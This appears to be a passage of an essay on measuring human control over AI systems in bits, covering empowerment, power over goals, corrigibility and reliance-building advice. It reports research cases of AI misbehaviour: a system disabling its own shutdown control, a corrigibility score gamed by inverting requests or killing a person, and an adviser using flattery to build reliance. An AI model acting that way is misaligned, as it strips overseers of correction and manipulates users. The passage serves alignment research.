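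Comparing the measured share with the share of an ideal operator is a partial safeguard. The weak students' 46% looks like substantial human control until we see that 12% would have been best. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, go further and separate two aspects of a single past decision. They first compare the judgment a person should have formed from all the evidence with the judgments that the system's evidence and the person's own evidence would each have supported alone. If the full judgment matches what the system's evidence alone supports, the person's contribution is 0, and if it matches the person's own evidence, the contribution is 1. Then they score how reasonable the chosen action was, as

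reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

The best action scores 1 and much worse actions score close to 0. The operator in the ruined-milk scenario scores 1 for obeying the alert, even though the milk was lost. The score is less helpful for an operator who checks after every alert, because it depends on the units. Checking is on average 737 shekels worse than flushing, which gives a score of practically 0 in shekels but e^(−0.737), or 0.48, in thousands of shekels. Anyone who uses the score in a dispute has to justify the scale as well as the costs.

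Douer and Meyer also warn that entropy describes a stable process, but people learn and get tired. They recommend measuring over periods when behavior is steady, as they did in the laboratory by leaving out the practice items. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) replaces the entropies with a measure of causal strength suited to changing situations. Saad and Meyer find that a person's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in ability, for instance from fatigue, and call the possible drop a "Responsibility Cliff". If the decline among Anthropic's testers was real, a figure for a whole session would hide such a change.

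### Bits in what people type

Steering is easier to measure where people leave a written instruction. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* defines the human share of a text as the bits settled by the prompt divided by the total bits in the finished text. The researchers tested this measure on real ChatGPT conversations, sampling 2,000 requests for help with creative writing and 500 for editing or rewriting. The human share was generally higher for editing. It was 92.9% when one user pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person, and 16.1% when another asked for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse.

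The measure also responds sensibly to deliberate changes. The share fell when the researchers gave a model the same title but asked for a longer abstract, and when they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. In another test, they had a model write 1,000 news articles and then twice asked it to add details and expand the text. The share fell in 87% of cases after the first expansion and 94% after the second.

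The share of a text's bits that the prompt determines can fall without people losing control over what they care about. If a text grows from 1,000 bits to 3,000 and the prompt determines 300 bits both times, the share falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The extra 2,000 bits might be a choice of adjectives or the main argument. The 300 bits are a more useful figure than the share for comparing a veto with steering, but a city would still want to know which parts of the text the prompt determines.

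Measuring only the prompt leaves out selection, which is the larger gap. Someone who has a model write 16 poems and keeps one makes a choice of up to 4 bits, but those bits don't appear in any prompt. The researchers accept that editing and selecting can be a real creative contribution and advise caution in copyright cases.

### Does a higher score mean a better interface?

These measurements matter mainly if more bits go with better results for the person. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) tested whether they do, using interfaces that translate a person's signals into actions, such as a system that turns eye movements into typing. It scored each interface by the mutual information between the person's command and the resulting change in the world, which can be calculated without knowing what the person was trying to do.

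One study tested a score for rating interfaces on 540,000 recorded moments from earlier experiments, in which people used their gaze to type or steer a simulated robot arm, or used a keyboard to land a spacecraft in a video game. In four of the five datasets, the score predicted how well people did at their tasks. The average rank correlation was moderate, at 0.43. In all five datasets, the interface with the highest score also had the best results.

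One set of spacecraft data at first gave the opposite result, with people who did worse getting higher scores. The assistant in that experiment kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands, so a command had little effect on the next moment and the score was low. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the spacecraft lands. When Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of commands on the end of the game instead of the next step, the correlation turned positive. They consider having to choose this time span the method's main limitation, because someone has to know in advance whether the user cares about the next moment or the final result.

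The same choice arises with coding agents. A safeguard that blocks some of a user's commands lowers the bits per command, but it may increase how many bits of the finished program the user's aims determine. Someone who reports only bits per command would count the safeguard as a loss of control.

In a further experiment, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. An algorithm adjusted the angle to raise the mutual information, without knowing people's targets. Within 30 minutes people were reaching their targets much more directly, and the rank correlation between score and success was 0.87. But the algorithm tended to settle on either no rotation or a half turn, which moves the cursor exactly opposite to the hand. People adapt easily to both. The result fits the earlier case of an AI system that always builds the plan after the one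 requested, since a consistent reversal loses no information.

Goal revelation, the more recent measure from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, covers the whole sequence of later states, so researchers don't have to choose between the next step and the last one. But its published tests are simulations, so the 2022 study is better evidence about people.

### When the controls change the request

An experiment on cheating gives a reason to doubt that people's preferences are fixed before they meet the interface, as every calculation so far has assumed. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for each point reported. One group made the reports themselves, while three other groups instructed a simple program to report for them. The first of these wrote a rule for each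 of the six faces ("if the roll is 2, report…"), the second picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program, and the third set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants controlled the reports | Possible choices | Most bits the choice could carry | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the ten reports themselves | 6¹⁰ | 25.8 | 95% |
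| Wrote six rules | 6⁶ | 15.5 | 75% |
| Picked training data | 3 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | 7 | 2.8 | 15% |

The study does not report the column of bits, which is calculated from its design. Honesty generally fell as control became coarser, but the number of bits can't fully explain this, because the dial has more settings than the choice of training data and produced far less honesty. Köbis and colleagues point to plausible deniability. To cheat by writing rules, people have to state the false report explicitly, while the dial lets them ask for profit and leave the dishonest part to the machine. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were very similar.

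Part of the gap may come from the share of options that counted as honest. Only one of the seven dial positions did, so a person who picked at random would be honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. With the training data, random choice would be honest 33% of the time. Assuming equal probabilities caused the same problem for the form with three ways to say no. But Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of the reported rolls instead of the honest-or-not categories, and their main findings held.

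People who wrote instructions in ordinary language behaved about as they did with explicit rules. Roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. So instructions in ordinary language kept requests closer to what people would do themselves than the dial did.

The dial may have changed what people wanted. Or they may have wanted extra money without having to see themselves as liars all along, and only some of the interfaces offered that. Either way, a city cannot survey councils about what they ask for under one procedure and assume that the same distribution applies to another. Actual preferences already depend on which councils we count, and they may also depend on the controls we are comparing. The experiment had no group that approved or rejected a report someone else had prepared, so we can only guess whether a veto makes people more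 willing to accept dishonesty than free instruction does. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

In a rough comparison from the same study, people had more control over language models than over human agents, because the models seldom refused. Language models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls. Human agents carried out at most about 40%, even though refusing cost them money, and many reported honestly instead. If a coin flip decides whether the instruction is to report honestly or to cheat fully, and any model or person that refuses to cheat reports honestly, the instruction gives about 0.86 bits of information about what a language model does and at most 0.24 bits about what a human agent does.

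### How chance adds bits

Estimates of mutual information from records are biased in favor of finely detailed controls. Suppose an AI system ignores the council's preference and flips a coin to choose between a clinic and a park. We run one trial with the preference set to the clinic and one with it set to the park. Half of the time the system builds different things in the two trials, so the preference appears to determine the outcome completely and we calculate 1 bit. The other half of the time it builds the same thing twice and we calculate 0. The average estimate is half a bit, although the true figure is 0.

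More trials reduce the error but don't remove it. In a finite sample the outcomes never divide perfectly evenly among the preferences, and the calculation treats every accidental unevenness as influence. If preference and outcome are really independent, the standard approximation for the average number of extra bits is

(number of preferences − 1) × (number of outcomes − 1) / (2 × number of trials × ln 2)

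where ln 2 is about 0.693. With eight preferences, eight outcomes and 100 trials, chance adds about 0.35 bits. With eight preferences and only two outcomes, as when the city either builds the clinic or leaves the lot empty, it adds about 0.05. The approximation is itself too low for the larger table, because 100 trials spread over 64 combinations leave many of them empty, and an exact calculation gives about 0.42.

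A free-instruction system that ignored its instructions would thus appear to give the council around 0.4 bits, not far below the 0.54 bits that a strict council really gets from a veto on one draft. A city that ran 100 trials of each procedure and compared the raw figures could wrongly conclude that the system was following instructions.

The simplest check is to shuffle the outcomes among the trials, which removes any real connection with the preferences, and calculate the mutual information again. The average over many shuffles estimates how much chance contributes, and the city can subtract it. By the formula, reducing the bias itself below 0.01 bits takes about 3,500 trials with eight outcomes and about 500 with two. Testing whole ten-line budgets would take far too many trials. If the city assumes that the system treats each line separately, it needs only a four-by-four table for each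 line, but 100 trials would still add about 0.65 bits of bias over the ten lines.

Reddy and colleagues faced the same shortage of data, because each person in the mouse experiment tried an interface for only ten rounds. They fitted their estimate on one part of the data, scored it on the rest, and used the scores only to rank interfaces. The students in the inspection experiments made 50 recorded decisions with each system. With two colors of light and two buttons, the small-sample bias is only about 0.014 bits, too small to explain the gaps between predicted and measured shares. The bias matters more for Anthropic's testers. At the late-session rates, an answer carried 0.002 bits about the danger of the command, and 300 answers unrelated to the commands would show slightly more than that on average.

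## What a number of bits leaves out

Even an exact figure in bits depends only on how outcomes vary with preferences. If we made some outcomes a thousand times more important, or swapped them around, the figure would stay the same. It therefore doesn't measure how much is at stake, whether people get what they want, or where their wants came from. Other measures fix each of these problems, but they all need extra assumptions.

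### Margins and reservoirs

In an invented example, an AI system prints a city's yearly notice about garbage collection, and the council chooses among four settings for each of ten layout features, such as the font and the margins. The system also proposes to sell the city's reservoir, which the council can only accept or reject. If all layouts are equally popular and half of all councils want to sell, the council has 20 bits of control over the notice and 1 bit over the reservoir. Few councils would give up the vote on the reservoir to keep control of the layout, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much a decision matters to them.

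The sale is serious partly because nobody can undo it, and a count over several years does reflect this. If the council votes each year on whether to lease the reservoir out for that year, ten votes allow 2¹⁰ histories, or up to 10 bits. If it votes each year on whether to sell for good, only eleven histories are possible (a sale in one of the ten years, or none), or at most 3.46 bits. But the count would be the same if the council were leasing or selling a park bench, so we also need to know how much the outcomes differ.

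One solution is to replace entropy with distance. Someone first assigns a distance to every pair of outcomes. We then take the average distance between the outcomes of two independently drawn preferences, and subtract the average distance between two outcomes of the same preference:

distance-weighted influence = average distance across preferences − average distance within a preference

The subtraction removes variation that is due to chance, as subtracting H(E|Ĉ) does in causal specificity. The statistician C. R. Rao used the average distance between two random draws to measure diversity.

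Suppose each layout feature that differs counts as $100, and the difference between selling the reservoir and keeping it counts as $50 million. Two random layouts differ in 7.5 of the ten features on average, so the council's influence over the notice is $750. Two random councils disagree about the sale half the time, so the council's influence over the reservoir is $25 million.

A second solution uses losses, which also depend on what the council wants. We calculate the average loss if the city always did the one thing that suits councils best on average, and subtract the average loss under the procedure. Suppose each unwanted layout setting costs the council $100, and an unwanted decision about the reservoir costs it $50 million.

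| Procedure | Bits | Weighted by distance | Weighted by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council chooses the layout | 20 | $750 | $750 |
| The council votes on the sale | 1 | $25 million | $25 million |
| The council votes on the sale, but the system reads yes as no | 1 | $25 million | −$25 million |

Distances correct for the stakes, but only the losses reveal that the last procedure does the opposite of what the council wants.

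Loss-weighting also needs a baseline, which is what the AI system would do without the vote. Suppose 90% of councils want to keep the reservoir. If the system would otherwise keep it every time, the average cost without a vote is $5 million, so the vote is worth $5 million. If the system would otherwise sell it every time, the average cost is $45 million, so the vote is worth $45 million. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) mentions a similar measure of harm, which compares how well off a person is when an AI agent acts and when it doesn't.

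Both solutions require someone to put margins and reservoirs on one scale. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which studies AI systems that can only give advice, runs into the same difficulty. It measures an adviser's power by total variation, the largest difference the adviser can make to the probability of any event. According to its supplement, a small change and a catastrophic one can get the same score, and a measure sensitive to the difference would need distances that the model doesn't include.

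### Aiming at what people want

The library council whose veto settled more bits and left it worse off shows that direction can matter without any misread votes. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that starts from direction. For his "optimization power", we rank all the possible outcomes by someone's preferences, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and calculate

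optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

For the empty lot with eight plans, a council scores 3 bits for getting its favorite plan, 2 bits for its second choice, 1 bit for its fourth and 0 for its last.

Optimization power measures how well the result fits the council's wishes, whoever brought it about. If the AI system picked plans at random, the council would still score 1.09 bits on average, even though its preference would determine 0 bits of the result. Optimization power therefore can't replace causal specificity, but the two complement each other.

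A simple success rate does much of the same work. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that success guarantees a certain number of bits, although bits don't guarantee success. Suppose that N goals are equally likely, that no outcome satisfies two of them, and that people attain their goal with probability p. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, their preferences settle at least

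log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ (N − 1)

bits. If 90% of councils get the plan they want out of eight, the minimum is 2.25 bits.

A second version of the bound allows goals to overlap. It needs only the share of people who attain their goal and the average number of goals an outcome satisfies, both of which can come from a system's logs. If each plan satisfies two of eight goals on average, a success rate of 90% guarantees 1.37 bits. Even a success rate of 0 can guarantee some bits. If the system always satisfies exactly one goal, and never the one the person wants, the minimum is 0.19 bits, because the outcome rules out one of the eight possible preferences. A city should therefore report the success rate alongside the bits.

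Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using this bound to monitor a system but warn against training the system on it, because that would corrupt the measurement. The result is also only as reliable as the record of what people were trying to do.

### Empowerment

Other measures drop actual preferences and ask what a person could do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a single quantity that any animal or robot would do well to increase. They noticed that useful things tend to provide options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, money lets a person do more things, and players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. Their measure is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

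empowerment = max I(A;S), over all distributions of A

A is the agent's next n actions, and S is what its sensors detect after the last of them. As with any channel capacity, duplicate actions don't increase the value, and calculating it requires no assumption about how often the agent takes each action. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, notes that an empowerment-driven agent does not act according to the distribution that reaches the maximum.

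Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether an option is useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness. If its eyes detect nothing that it does, evolution toward higher empowerment would remove them. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

### Counting attainable goals

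Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a rival that counts the goals a person can attain. Let V(g) be the probability that a person who pursued goal g would reach it. Then

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so goals the person can't reliably achieve count for less. Someone who can choose among k guaranteed results has log₂ k bits.

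Their example compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. On the empty lot, a council might be able to ask for "a building" and get the clinic or the library at random, or ask for "open ground" and get the park or the garden at random. It can then reach each of the four goals with probability ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the council has 0 bits of power. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because its request always determines which kind of project it gets.

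Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from axioms. One axiom requires that a person's power rise when some probability of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be above 1. They favor ζ = 2, partly because it treats two extreme cases symmetrically. A person who can bring about any of k results with certainty has log₂ k bits, and a person who gets one of the k at random has −log₂ k. They also discount delays. A goal scores 1 if it already holds, and otherwise γ (a number below 1) times its average score at the next step.

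If γ is close enough to 1 that it can be ignored, the two measures agree on most procedures for the empty lot. The table counts nine goals (the eight plans and an empty lot) and assumes that the council can always refuse everything.

| Procedure | Empowerment | Power over goals |
|---|---|---|
| Veto on the clinic | 1 | 1 |
| Menu of four plans | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Free instruction | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Menu of the clinic in four colors | 2.32 | 1 |
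| Free instruction, but the system builds the next plan on the list | 3.17 | 0 |

None of these figures depends on how many councils want the clinic. The menu of colors adds to the council's power over goals only if the list of goals distinguishes colors. The last row assumes that the council keeps naming the plan it wants. If it noticed the pattern and asked for the plan before the one it wanted, it would regain all 3.17 bits, so power over goals depends on a model of how people behave.

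The best number of options also depends on that model. In the 2026 paper, a person facing k options picks the wanted one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19. People then pick the option they want 53% of the time, and their power is 2.4 bits. With 100 options, they pick it only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. Empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6 because it is calculated as if people never chose by mistake.

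Mistakes are also a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person means to order A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the AI system obeys at once, the score of each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts over whenever the second answer differs from the first, the score rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers the score slightly because of the delay. A person who steers can therefore benefit from a veto over their own instruction. Heitzig and Potham argue that a system built to maximize empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

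Their work also addresses stakes when several people are involved. They add up −2^(−power) over everyone, so going from 0 bits to 1 raises the total by ½, while going from 20 bits to 21 raises it by less than a millionth. No amount of extra power for someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking another person's last bit. Adding up empowerment or causal specificity directly would allow such a trade.

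The measure could still reward behavior that many people would reject. Heitzig and Potham analyze a system that is built to increase human power and can disable its own controls. In most cases, the system leaves people a pause button but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce their power.

### Changing the system

Some people would care more about that button than about any single decision. "Corrigibility" is the property of an AI system that lets people correct or change it. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner measures it, taking his inspiration from empowerment:

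corrigibility = max I(human policy now; AI policy n steps later), over all distributions of human policies

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The human policies are limited to those a person could think of and carry out. In Turner's toy example, a person and an AI system decide whether to paint a room red or blue, and the person can reprogram the system at a terminal. A system that disables the terminal at the start, or forces one color whatever the person does, has the minimum corrigibility.

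The library's council could have real influence over every budget and still score 0 here if it could not stop the system from asking for as much money as possible. If the council could switch the system between that aim and proposing the budget the council wants, it would have 1 bit.

Turner presents this as a measure of one aspect of corrigibility, and as unsafe for a capable AI system to optimize. A system could score highly by always adopting the opposite of the policy people asked for, or by killing a person just before making the change they had requested.

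A commenter on the post objects that a number of bits doesn't reflect the stakes of the choice. If there are 10³⁰ good policies for an AI system and 10⁵⁰ bad ones, a person who could choose any of the good ones would have about 100 bits, while a person who could choose only among the bad ones would have about 166. The commenter suggests weighting the changes by human utility, or by how likely people are to want them. Either weighting would bring back the assumptions that the maximum was meant to avoid.

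### Whose preferences they are

All these measures can be high even when an AI system has influenced what people want. Suppose a council can name any plan for the lot, but takes advice from the AI system first. The system always recommends the clinic and persuades half of all councils to want it, whatever they wanted before. The council's preference settles all 3 bits if we set it after the advice, but only 1.34 if we set it before, because half of the time the city builds the clinic regardless.

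The simplest reply is therefore to intervene earlier in the chain. By the data-processing inequality, the number of bits cannot rise as we move the intervention back, and any drop is the part due to the advice. But a drop doesn't show that the advice was bad, just as it didn't for the briefings that left every council wanting a park.

Turner's post suggests a way to tell good advice from manipulation. Honest persuasion works with what people want, so those who like red shoes buy red ones and those who like blue shoes buy blue ones. If people buy red shoes whatever they want, the seller has manipulated them. For the lot, we could set the councils' broader aims, such as better health or more places to play, and check whether their final plans still depend on those aims. If news that the nearest hospital is closing persuades only the councils that care about health to want a clinic, the plans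 still reflect the councils' aims. However, someone has to decide which aims are the deeper ones, and the AI system may have shaped those too.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* supplies a model of how influence grows, though it covers only how often people follow advice. It leaves changes in what they want to future work. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages change ε:

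ε next = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, such as through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The paper gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone, though their goals haven't changed.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with ε because reliant users question answers less. A message that builds reliance lowers approval a little now and raises it in every later round. In the paper's numerical example, the message lowers approval by 0.1 and then adds 0.01 per round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, a message sent in the first round adds only 0.097 over the 14 later rounds, so the adviser never sends one. With 16 rounds, it adds 0.102, so the adviser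 does.

If the session has no length limit and reliance doesn't fade, ε rises to about 0.47 before the adviser stops. If each round counts only 1% less than the one before, ε reaches about 0.9. For a council whose adviser always recommends the clinic, an ε of 0.9 would reduce the preference's influence from 3 bits to 0.26. A city that measured influence only when it installed the system would miss the decline.

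The paper measures a person's power by what they can guarantee:

guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of the min over the adviser's messages of the value the person gets

In its smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one without advice. With reliance ε, the person can guarantee 1 − ε per round. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε, because the remaining ε depends on the adviser continuing to do so. Similarly, the council whose AI system always drafts the council's favorite plan depends on the system continuing to do so, even though the council's preference settles all 3 bits.

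A cap on ε that the adviser can't change limits how much of this guarantee people lose. Resetting the adviser's influence after each short session removes its incentive to build reliance. According to the paper, neither measure undoes the effects of advice that people have already followed. The model also treats a person's unaided ability as fixed, so it leaves out the loss of skills through disuse.

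### What each measure assumes

Dropping the distribution of preferences usually means supplying something else in its place:

| Measure | Needs a distribution over preferences or goals? | What else someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal specificity | Yes | Which outcomes count as different |
| Distance-weighted influence | Yes | A distance between every two outcomes |
| Loss-weighted control | Yes | A loss for each preference and outcome, and a baseline |
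| Optimization power | Only for an average over people | A full ranking, and a way of counting outcomes |
| Empowerment | No | A time span, and which later states count as different |
| Power over goals | No, but it needs a list of goals | A model of how people pursue each goal, ζ and γ |
| Turner's corrigibility | No | The policies that people could carry out, and a time span |
| Guaranteed value | No | A value scale for the person, and a model of how advice works |

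The list of goals acts partly as a distribution, because every goal on it counts equally. If nine housing designs replaced the housing plan on the list, the council's power under free instruction would rise from 3.17 bits to 4.09, while a veto on the clinic would stay at 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance when a list divides some goals more finely than others. They also suggest that a system could learn which goals people have and weight the sum accordingly, which would make the distribution explicit again.

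They also suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, to avoid choosing a list. But then a blue clinic and a green one are different goals, so the menu of four colors gives the council 2.32 bits of power over goals, the same as its empowerment.
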